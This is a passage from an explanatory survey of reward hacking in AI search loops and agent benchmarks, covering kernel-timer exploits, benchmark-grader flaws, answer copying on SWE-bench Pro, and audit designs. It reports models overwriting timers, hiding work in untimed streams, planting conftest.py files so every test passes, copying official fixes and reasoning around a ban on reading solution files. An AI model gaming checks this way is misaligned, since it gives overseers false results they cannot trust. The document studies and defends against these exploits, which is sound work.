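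In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Gergely Bérczi describes about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments on a simplified version of this problem. The evaluator simulates up to 30 blow-ups for each test shape. In the later versions, it counts a violation whenever five steps pass without a new lowest value.

In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve exploited the tests with functions based on signals that track time, such as the number of "exceptional divisors" created so far. Blowing up adds these components to the shape, so their number works as a step counter. A function that subtracts this counter from 1,000 falls at every step of every test, but it would also fall in a process that never ended, so its decrease is not evidence that the process ends.

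Bérczi made two repairs. He restricted the input to a fixed list of numbers describing the current shape, and he had the evaluator run each function twice on the same input and reject it if the answers differed. The second repair stops functions that keep a hidden memory or use random numbers. That repair alone wouldn't have stopped the step counter, because a function that receives the step count as an input gives the same answer both times.

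The inputs later included some information about earlier steps again, because genuine methods for removing singular points also use it. One of the 26 permitted inputs is the total weight of the exceptional components at the current point, and each winning function contains a part that falls as this total grows. The total is an imperfect step counter, since the simulator also drops components that no longer meet the centre of the next blow-up. It would still be worth removing this input to see how much of the winning functions' success remains.

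The benchmark had a separate weakness: a function could pass every test and still break the five-step rule on other cases. After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on the 71 test shapes. A second version, whose values are whole numbers and so cannot decrease forever, also scored 71 out of 71. Then another language model, GPT-5.2 Pro, found a polynomial outside the benchmark on which the second function broke the rule. Bérczi added the polynomial and other difficult cases to the benchmark, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve had a new function that scored 100 out of 100.

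That polynomial had been a held-out test for the old function but was training material for the new one, so the new function's perfect score is weak evidence that it will work on other polynomials. Bérczi therefore presents the general claim as a conjecture. His rule during the project was to add harder cases whenever a function passed too easily, which is a sensible response to a perfect score from a search.

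### Eleven mathematicians and their loopholes

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and published several papers from them. The study found that reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user's program had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". These programs are written in Python, which lets a program define its own kind of list and choose what length it reports. If an evaluator rewards a long list of valid points, such a program could return three points and report 3,000. An evaluator can prevent this by copying the output into an ordinary list and counting the entries itself.

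Another user found that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". To reduce the problem, AlphaEvolve's developers had added a "critique agent", which reads the evaluator before a run and looks for weaknesses that led to past exploits. It was good at finding the common weaknesses, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the search.

The users learned to start with short runs, watch what happened, fix the evaluator and try again. They kept runs of several days for setups that had held up in these short runs. They seldom read the winning programs, many of which were over 1,000 lines long, and instead inspected the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of them. This is reasonable when the object is the result, because a valid arrangement of spheres is valid no matter how strange the program that found it is. It would be a poor way to check a sorting program,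 because there the program itself is the result.

Some loopholes come from efforts to help the search. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. Counting the cuts gave AlphaEvolve almost no guidance, because most changes leave the count the same. A developer suggested accepting incomplete solutions, with a large penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician pointed out that in such problems "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". Georgiev and colleagues had faced the same trade-off with cylinders that must all touch each other, where a score based on distances worked better than a count of the cylinders that touched.

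A graded score makes the search easier, but it also rewards near misses that have no mathematical value. The users therefore also tracked the best score among candidates with no violations.

### Kernels that copied the reference

Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) have the longest public record of exploits and repairs. A *kernel* is a small GPU program that performs one step of an AI model's work, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains 250 kernel-writing tasks. In each task, a language model receives an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, and has to write a faster kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The evaluator compares the outputs of the two programs on random inputs, then times both.

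The Japanese company Sakana AI built an early discovery system, the AI CUDA Engineer, in February 2025. Later that year, members of the same team reported that such systems exploit loopholes in their evaluators, and proposed stricter tests.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to PyTorch, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In early experiments, a small model often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it in a few extra lines. Under this scoring rule, a copy of the PyTorch code earns about 1.3 points, while a correct kernel that runs at half of PyTorch's speed earns 0.8. The small model could hardly write a correct kernel, so copying was probably the only way it could earn points, and training reinforced it.

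A stronger model copied less, but when a task chained several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and left the harder, compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators. Leaving the convolution to PyTorch counts as an exploit here because the training was supposed to teach the model to write kernels, though a company that only wants a faster program might be happy with it.

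With these rules in place, the trained model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed on 100 new tasks, compared with 0.53 for the model before training. Both figures use the best of 16 attempts per task, each with eight rounds of revision. The trained model's average attempt reached only 0.40, counting failures as zero.

### Work that the timer missed

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit of a flaw in KernelBench's timer. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench measured the time between a start marker and an end marker in the main stream. The model learned to write kernels that ran the calculation in a second stream. This left the main stream almost empty, so the GPU reached the end marker at once. The outputs were still correct when the evaluator compared them, because it waited for every stream to finish first.

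Of the 250 kernels, 82 ran work on streams that the timer did not wait for, which produced a false overall speed-up of 18 times. If the other 168 averaged a speed-up of 3 times, these 82 must have averaged nearly 50. Li and colleagues found that instructions to the model were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to wait for all of a kernel's streams before recording the end time.

GitHub users found a second exploit. The kernel returned an object that looked like a finished matrix but held the two inputs, and it multiplied them only when the evaluator compared the output with the reference, after timing had ended. The fix is to check, before timing ends, that the output is an ordinary PyTorch object with real data in memory.

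Other kernels stored their results under the memory address of the input and returned the old result when a new input arrived at the same address. The correctness check allows small numerical differences, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass. Some kernels reduced the size of the task.

Li and colleagues also reran suspicious results. They accepted a speed-up above 3, or more than twice the previous best, only if a run on a second GPU came within 10 per cent of it. Rerunning catches lucky timings but not exploits such as the second stream. To catch exploits, they had another language model examine the code after a sudden jump in reward, and gave it the three most similar known exploits for comparison.

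The current version of *CUDA-L1* reports an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The average is so much higher because a few kernels had very large speed-ups, the largest by a factor of 120. Large speed-ups can be legitimate, as in one task that multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary one. The PyTorch version builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies all the zeros. The new kernel scales each row of the other matrix instead, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast.

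### NVIDIA's list of exploits

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA built a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks and tested teams of AI agents on it. The researchers' checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5 per cent of the total.

| Exploit | Effect | Repair | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | The kernel calculates with fewer digits than the task requires | Tighter limits on numerical error | 259 |
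| Replaced timer | The kernel overwrites the timing function | Check that the function's memory address has not changed | 134 |
| Second stream | The timer misses the work | Ban extra streams | 100 |
| Reused output | The kernel returns a stored result | Copy the inputs to a new address before every run | 67 |
| Deferred computation | The work happens after the clock stops | Accept only ordinary, finished outputs | not given |

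There are therefore 134 real cases like the doctored clock in the invented sorting example. Lower precision is less clearly an exploit. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within tight limits, since some tasks don't need full precision.

One exploit could easily have been an honest bug of the kind a human programmer might write. CUDA can record a series of GPU operations and replay them later with less overhead. In one submission, the recording missed the kernel's real work because that work had gone to a different stream. The first pass did the calculation and filled in the output, so the kernel passed the correctness check. The evaluator then timed the replays, which did nothing, so the kernel appeared faster than it was.

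Banning extra streams also rules out legitimate uses of them, which Lin and colleagues accept because the large kernels in their benchmark seldom benefit from them. A language model reads the code of every submission for tricks that the automatic checks miss, but some agents had embedded precompiled machine code as a block of text, which bypasses source code review.

The benchmark's scoring rule provides a further check. For each task, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware allows, T_min. It is the larger of two times: the one needed for the arithmetic at the GPU's top speed and the one needed to move the data. With T_base for an existing good kernel and T for the new one, the score is

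S = (T_base − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min))

The existing kernel scores 0.5, and one that runs as fast as the hardware allows scores 1. If T_min is 50 microseconds and T_base is 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A reported time of 40 is below the hardware limit, so it triggers a review. This catches the most extreme exploits, but a doctored clock that shows 55 microseconds would pass and score 0.91.

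The baselines also came from a search. Agents worked in rounds, each round could build on the valid kernels from the previous one, and the fastest kernel that passed the checks became the new baseline. Choosing the fastest kernel also tends to select any exploit that the checks missed, and an exploit in the baseline would make every later legitimate kernel look slow, so Lin and colleagues have a person review each proposed baseline.

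### A slow opponent

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven language models on KernelBench with added hidden tests and a faster PyTorch baseline. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, so on average its kernels were slower than the code they replaced.

The hidden tests target kernels that rely on the kind of numbers in the visible test. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test contained no negative numbers, so the answer was correct, and the reported speed-up was 374×.

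The same kernel did the computation properly for inputs of any other size, so tests with new sizes would have missed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes and changed the values, multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed most of the failures.

One such kernel distorts the arithmetic mean speed-up far more than the geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use. If 99 kernels run exactly as fast as PyTorch and one has a reported speed-up of 374x, the arithmetic mean is 4.7x and the geometric mean is 1.06x.

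The change to PyTorch concerns a single setting. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that multiply matrices up to eight times as fast, with a small loss of precision, but KernelBench had left them switched off in the PyTorch version. A model could therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by switching them on in its own kernel. On tasks that chain several operations, the new setting alone cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they cut the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new setting lowered it to 0.90.

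Most of the false gain on chained operations therefore came from a comparison that people had set up, so searching the kernels for cheats would not have found it. In another number format, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chained tasks, which suggests that its skill at combining operations is real.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which KernelBench does not take into account. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 per cent used more peak memory than PyTorch. About two-thirds used less, but only 36 per cent did on the largest tasks, which are complete AI models. A company that chose kernels by speed alone could run out of memory when running such models.

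### Exploits that nobody noticed

These percentages don't measure how likely a new search loop is to produce an exploit. The 82 kernels in *CUDA-L1* are a third of the final kernels (one per task), and training had pushed the model that produced them towards the flaw. NVIDIA's 14.5 per cent is a share of all submissions, including early attempts. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the hidden tests changed the result on 14 per cent of tasks, but they also reject kernels with unintentional numerical errors. The AlphaEvolve reports give no counts.

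The counts also include only exploits that somebody found. Outsiders discovered the deferred computation in *CUDA-L1*. After all their corrections, Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four as exploits. Those four would not include an exploit that only one model noticed or that both missed. A team that never notices its exploit announces the result as a record instead of writing a case report.

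Genuine discoveries are easier to count, because some come with evidence that doesn't depend on the search's score. These reports contain at least five: the Kakeya sets in three, four and five dimensions, the new limit on ω, and the kernel that skips the zeros of a diagonal matrix. In all five, a mathematical argument covers every input, including those that no evaluator tried. The total is higher, since the AlphaEvolve users published other results.

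## Surveys of evaluators: how many can be passed without doing the work

Several research groups have examined evaluators in bulk to find out how common exploitable ones are, since case reports can't show this. They often did so before anyone had run a search against the evaluators. They mostly chose agent benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, usually with automatic grading, used to compare AI models. A search loop that uses one of these graders inherits its flaws.

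### Scoring without solving anything

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. They first reviewed known exploits and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent changes files or programs that the evaluator uses |
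| Answers within reach | The agent copies the solution from a file or a public web page |
| Evaluator runs submitted text as code | The submission contains commands that change the score |
| Unprotected model judge | The answer includes instructions to the judge |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords earn the marks |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Meeting an easier condition earns full marks |
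| Trust in untrusted output | The agent alters the test results that the evaluator reads |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access it doesn't need |

BenchJack first installs the benchmark and maps where the evaluator handles anything the agent can influence. It then looks for the eight classes of flaw, partly with fixed rules, such as a search for commands that run text as code. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them. BenchJack can read the evaluator's code while it searches, but the finished exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation.

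Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine is SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. The evaluator applies the agent's changes, restores the official test files and runs the tests. But the testing tool automatically loads a file called conftest.py, and the evaluator doesn't remove one the agent has added. Nine lines in that file are enough to make every test show as passed.

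BenchJack found 219 flaws, but that number is a poor guide to how many tasks are exposed. Most of the flaws affect either one task or a whole benchmark, and a single flaw in shared grading code can expose every task.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drops on those four to design features such as better separation between agent and evaluator. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share was below 10 per cent on all four and zero on two. Patches did little for benchmarks that run the agent and the evaluator in the same process, because the agent could get around each new check.

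### Adding a solver to the attack and repair

An evaluator that rejects every submission can't be exploited, so a repair must also let legitimate work pass. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its method.

An initial survey covered 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three language models received each task's description and an instruction to pass without doing the work. They did not see the evaluator's code. The models passed 4,848 times, and a model judge classed three-quarters of these passes as exploits. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent.

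Many tasks had several weaknesses. One asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent could pass by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. It could also install empty packages with the right names, or start a dummy process that looked like the display. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the others, so Zhong and colleagues repair evaluators in rounds. Each round has three roles:

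1. A *hacker* makes up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop declares the task robust and stops.
2. A *fixer* edits the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If the edited evaluator rejects its work, the loop discards the edit.

In the full version, the hacker can read the evaluator's code, and fixers share their repairs to code that several tasks use.

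Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench, the GPU benchmark whose exploits are described in the case reports, using a fairly weak model as both hacker and fixer. For the final test, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits that the loop had not been given. All the attacks targeted one task because the tasks share an evaluator.

| KernelBench evaluator | Published exploits that pass | Honest solutions that pass |
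|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 98% |
| Final round, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 98% |

The fall from 62 per cent to zero is real, but the loop's final evaluator also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. It didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function. After the run, they showed the fixer some rejected honest solutions and had it relax the rules. This readmitted no exploits in the final round, but it readmitted many in round 5.

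On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a language model did act as solver, the success rate of published exploits fell only from 50 to 39 per cent, and that of Gemini's attacks without hints fell from 39 to 17 per cent. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent.

### Why 16 per cent and nearly all can both be right

Suppose the company has 50 programs to speed up and scores them all with the same timer. An auditor who reads the timer's code sees that a candidate can replace it, and reports that all 50 tasks are exploitable. Agents that see only the task descriptions might find a shortcut on eight tasks, or 16 per cent. Both figures are correct for the same evaluator, because the auditor counts the tasks that can be exploited, while the lower figure counts only those where the agents found a shortcut.

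Both surveys covered an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all 89 tasks, while Zhong and colleagues' models exploited 13. BenchJack could read the grading code and needed only one weakness that all the tasks shared. The models had to discover an exploit anew on each task.

The surveys also define an exploitable task differently. BenchJack counts a task as exploitable if a purpose-built exploit works under the rules of a normal run. Zhong and colleagues counted a task only if one of three models exploited it. They treated a task that the models solved honestly or failed to pass as safe, even if its evaluator had an obvious hole.

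Even within Zhong and colleagues' work, the share of tasks found exploitable depends on the procedure. Their survey found 28 of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks exploitable (36 per cent). When Gemini later attacked each of the 77 three times, it passed at least once on 56 per cent, although about a tenth of all passing attacks in that experiment may have been honest solutions. The 16 per cent is therefore best read as the share those models found exploitable with that much effort, and it will tend to rise with better models or more attempts.

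### Exploits in ordinary runs

In both surveys, the models had been told to cheat. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations for cheating that nobody had requested. Three language models read each transcript and rated their confidence that it contained cheating. People then checked every apparent success.

Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a specified security flaw, the figure was 4.8 per cent. In one case, GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server was down.

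These averages don't show the differences between models. CAISI found that o4-mini had fitted its code to the tests or removed a check in five SWE-bench Verified tasks, 1 per cent of its total. CAISI found no such cases among the other four models.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess the secret answer, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the evaluator restores the test files before grading. AISI also counted attempts when it found that every model it tested had cheated, so its finding doesn't conflict with CAISI's low success rates.

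### How many accepted passes were unearned

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the work doesn't show the intended ability. An unearned pass is also a *violation* if there is evidence that the agent deliberately used an improper method that affected its grade. CAISI's definition of cheating leaves out intent, so it is closer to *unearned* than to *violation*.

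The category also includes honest mistakes that a grader missed, and some borderline cases. One agent wrote all seven requested tests, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the required one.

Summed across all models, 313 of 3,391 passed tasks, or 9 per cent, had an unearned pass. The share was 38 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, against about 5 per cent on the other four benchmarks together. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and has 731 public tasks. In many of the violations, the agent copied the official repair from the project's version history.

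| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks attempted | Passed | With an unearned pass | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (three attempts per task) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 31 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 73 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 4 | 92 |

Removing the unearned passes reverses some rankings. Fable 5 passed 16 more tasks than Fable 5.1, but it copied more answers, and Fable 5.1 had more than twice as many earned passes.

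The table doesn't show that the newest models are more honest, because Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to version histories or the internet, and the newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. But passing fewer tasks doesn't fully explain Fable 5.1's lower violation rate. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, its rate was 11 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Fable 5.

### What correction did to the scores

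Subtracting every pass in which a model copied a fix can understate its ability, because the model might have been able to write the fix itself. Rerunning the benchmark without access to the answers is a fairer correction. Jain did this for the coding company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Subtracting those runs would have lowered its score from 87.1 to about 32 per cent. When Jain removed the version history and restricted internet access, the score fell only to 73.0 per cent.

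The model therefore still passed enough tasks to make up for about three-quarters of the copied repairs. It may have solved these tasks itself, or reproduced some repairs from its training data. The effect also varies between models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 dropped from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model copied the official repair from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

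Correcting tasks can also raise scores. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and many of the defects had made the evaluator reject correct work. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. Under the instructions, an agent that couldn't read an application's name had to use the folder's name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No model passed until the instructions mentioned removing ".app", after which all five systems tested did.

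On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 per cent. A loop using the old evaluator would have rejected some good candidates and kept some bad ones.

### Exploitable and exploited

Three benchmarks appear both in the surveys of flaws and in the studies of ordinary runs.

| Benchmark | BenchJack's exploit | Models told to cheat, without the grading code | Successful cheating in ordinary runs |
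|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | nearly all tasks | not measured | 0.3% of runs |
| SWE-bench Pro | nearly all tasks | not measured | 0–73% of passed tasks |
| Terminal-Bench | nearly all tasks | 15% of tasks | 0–13% of passed tasks |

The figures in the last column have different denominators and come from different models, and the Terminal-Bench figures come from different versions of the benchmark. These differences are too small to explain the gap between the first and last columns. An evaluator can be completely exploitable and still give mostly sound scores, because most models don't look for the flaw or don't use it.

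Models also don't necessarily use the flaw that an auditor ranks highest. BenchJack's main exploit on SWE-bench Pro interferes with the grading, but agents in ordinary runs mostly looked up the answer. A company that repaired only the grading code would still have let agents look up answers.

Most of these ordinary runs gave a model one attempt per task. A search loop makes many attempts, which moves it from the last column towards the first.

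### What a check before the search can establish

A working exploit is conclusive evidence of a flaw, because anyone can run it and see the evaluator give full marks for no work. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the evaluator is sound. If a hacker succeeds in half of its attempts and the attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail one time in eight, and the hacker-fixer loop would then classify the task as robust.

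In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker couldn't read the evaluator's code and the fixers didn't share repairs. The loop of attacks and repairs classified the evaluator as robust after two rounds, but 52 per cent of the published exploits still passed. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks without hints succeeded 61 per cent of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

Even the full version's result of zero covers only a fixed set of attacks. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and tested the same programs against every version of the evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker did adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended, five rounds after the published ones had stopped working.

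Blocking one exploit can also lead an agent to use another. Luo and colleagues removed an answer from a project's version history and confirmed that the old exploit failed, but new agents read a remaining copy of the hidden test elsewhere in one in seven attempts. Without internet access, some of Dan and colleagues' agents forged software packages they could no longer download. The forgeries passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the evaluator applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. Grading in a clean copy is therefore a stronger defence than a list of forbidden tricks, though it can't stop a forgery inside the submission itself.

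Some flaws cannot be fixed within the evaluator. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The grader can check only that the file is gone, which is also true after an ordinary deletion.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that stricter rules can also block legitimate strategies. CAISI changed its own CVE-Bench rules to let models download the target's source code, as human researchers do. In the hacker-fixer experiment, a fixer added a check that compared a repaired statistical program's internal calculations with a reference. The check stopped agents from faking the repair, but it also rejected legitimate programs that used a slightly different method.

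A solver reduces this risk only for the kinds of solution it writes, which are likely to be ordinary, while a discovery loop is meant to find unusual ones. After seeing enough false thousandfold speed-ups, a fixer might reasonably reject any kernel reported to be more than 50 times as fast as PyTorch. That rule would have rejected the genuine kernel that skips the zeros of a diagonal matrix.

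## Audits of the winners: what each design catches and misses

Rounds of attack and repair can remove many flaws from an evaluator before a search starts, but nobody can show that none are left. A company therefore also needs to audit the winner, which means checking it in a way that the search did not optimise for. Researchers have tried at least six audit designs, from rerunning the winner to reading everything the agent did, and each misses some kind of false gain.

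### Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) audited a loop in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed controllers for a simulated spacecraft. Claude chose settings such as the size of a neural network and the number of training examples, and the network then learned to imitate an optimal controller. In the first task, the network's score was its average distance from the target at the end of a flight, so lower was better. Training starts from random numbers that depend on a "seed", so the same settings give different scores with different seeds.

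The search tried each group of settings with one seed. The audit then had four steps:

1. Train the original settings with ten seeds to measure the noise.
2. Retrain the leading candidates with ten new seeds.
3. Accept a candidate only if its average beats the original's by at least two standard deviations of that noise and every run meets the safety rules.
4. Undo the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter.

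The original settings missed the target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the winner missed by 0.10. That difference is 15 standard deviations, so luck was not a plausible explanation. The reruns were more useful for choosing between finalists. In a second task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The settings with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, while another finalist averaged 0.38. Without the reruns, Jain and Linares would have kept the worse settings.

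Their threshold is strict. With ten runs on each side and equal noise, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so a gain must be about 4.5 standard errors to pass. Late in a search, many real gains are smaller than that. A company could instead compare the gain with its standard error and add runs until the result is clear, using the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how many it needs.

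The fourth step also has a limitation. In the first task, four of the nine changes made no measurable difference when undone alone, but undoing all four together raised the error from 0.10 to 0.19 metres.

A rerun changes only the seed. The simulated spacecraft still flies under the same equations that produced its training examples, so if those equations omit something important about real flight, all ten runs will give the same misleading figure. Special-casing and a clock that has been tampered with also pass this audit, because a rerun leaves them in place.

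### Measuring the target another way

The next audit replaces the test data, the checker or both. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents in a loop modelled on autoresearch, with shortcuts planted in the data instead of the evaluator's code. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, and many rows share a source, such as a customer. Each customer has its own offset, which the other columns don't reveal. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up the offset. The hidden test contains only new customers, for whom the lookup is useless.

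A company that set aside a random tenth of its rows would have missed this shortcut, because the same customers would appear in both sets. To catch it, the new data must differ from the old in the ways that future data will.

Model judges classed 57 per cent of all runs as reward hacking. On the two tasks with a planted lookup, the prediction error rose by a median of 1.0 from the public to the hidden test in the runs classed as hacking, and by 0.01 in the others. Prasad and colleagues had shown the judges the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A worse score on the hidden test is weak evidence of hacking by itself, since about 70 per cent of the other runs also did slightly worse.

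A large gap shows that a gain is false, but a company has to look further to find the cause, as it does with *SpecBench*'s hidden tests. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so an honest method can beat 50 per cent only by luck. The smallest version has only 20 public test rows, and the best of 50 random classifiers would score about 75 per cent on them. Luck alone could therefore produce a gap of about 25 points, which was also the median gap in the runs judged as hacking.

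Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, applied this kind of audit to faster algorithms. They froze each eligible final program, ran it on 32 official test inputs that the search had not used, and did not use the results for selection. During development, their system led four rivals by an average of 0.12 to 0.15. On the new inputs it led by 0.04 to 0.11, though these figures cover seven tasks instead of twelve. On one matrix-factorisation task, which had shown one of the largest gains in development, it trailed by 0.27.

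The new inputs went through the same kind of correctness check, so a mistake in that check could have gone unnoticed. Guo and colleagues also allow a stronger audit, in which somebody writes an independent checker from the specification. For the sorting program, this checker could ignore stored answers and test whether the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input. It would still miss excessive memory use unless somebody added a memory limit to the specification.

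Measuring one winner gives only one comparison. Measuring a sample of the top candidates in the same way gives more, and also provides the labels for Gui and colleagues' check of the top of the ranking.

### Breaking an average into its parts

A winner can improve the average while damaging something the company needs. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found an example in a global vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicts too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions raises the global score but can make them less accurate for boreal forests, which do burn.

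| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger reduction | 0.6774 | −0.086 | rejected |
| Gentler reduction | 0.6767 | −0.004 | accepted |

An average can hide such a loss. If boreal forests carry 5 per cent of the weight, a fall of 0.086 there lowers the global score by 0.0043, and a rise of 0.005 everywhere else more than offsets it.

The agent never saw the regional groupings. A separate judge, running on the same model as the agent, compared the candidates by region and decided. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent shouldn't decide, because it is optimising the misleading score and can't act again once it has stopped. They first added a paragraph to the agent's instructions, but that didn't improve the final candidates. Their clearest evidence for the outside judge is a single run, so nobody knows how often the judge would change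 the outcome.

This audit takes almost no extra work if the evaluator keeps separate results for each part, but the company should choose the important parts beforehand. If it tests 20 parts, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem worse by luck. Rerunning the suspicious part shows whether it is really worse. The audit cannot reveal a quality that the evaluator never recorded. It also misses errors that make every part look better, such as a clock that runs slow on every list.

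### Setting traps

An agent can pass an ordinary task honestly or by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ruled out honest passes, as Vaid later did, by making the tests contradict the written specification. Any pass therefore revealed an exploit. In one version, they changed the expected answer in a single test, and in another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

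On tasks built from real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the first kind and 54 per cent of the second. It passed only 2.9 per cent of contest problems with one changed test.

The other kind of trap leaves the task solvable and adds bait. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced the method in text games, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied it to the 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's official solution and tests in a folder on the agent's machine and installed software that recorded each time the agent opened or changed those files. Their 2,225 runs cost about $2,500.

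| Runs in which the agent accessed the files | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

In one of the forbidden cases, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction ruled out reading the files but not running them.

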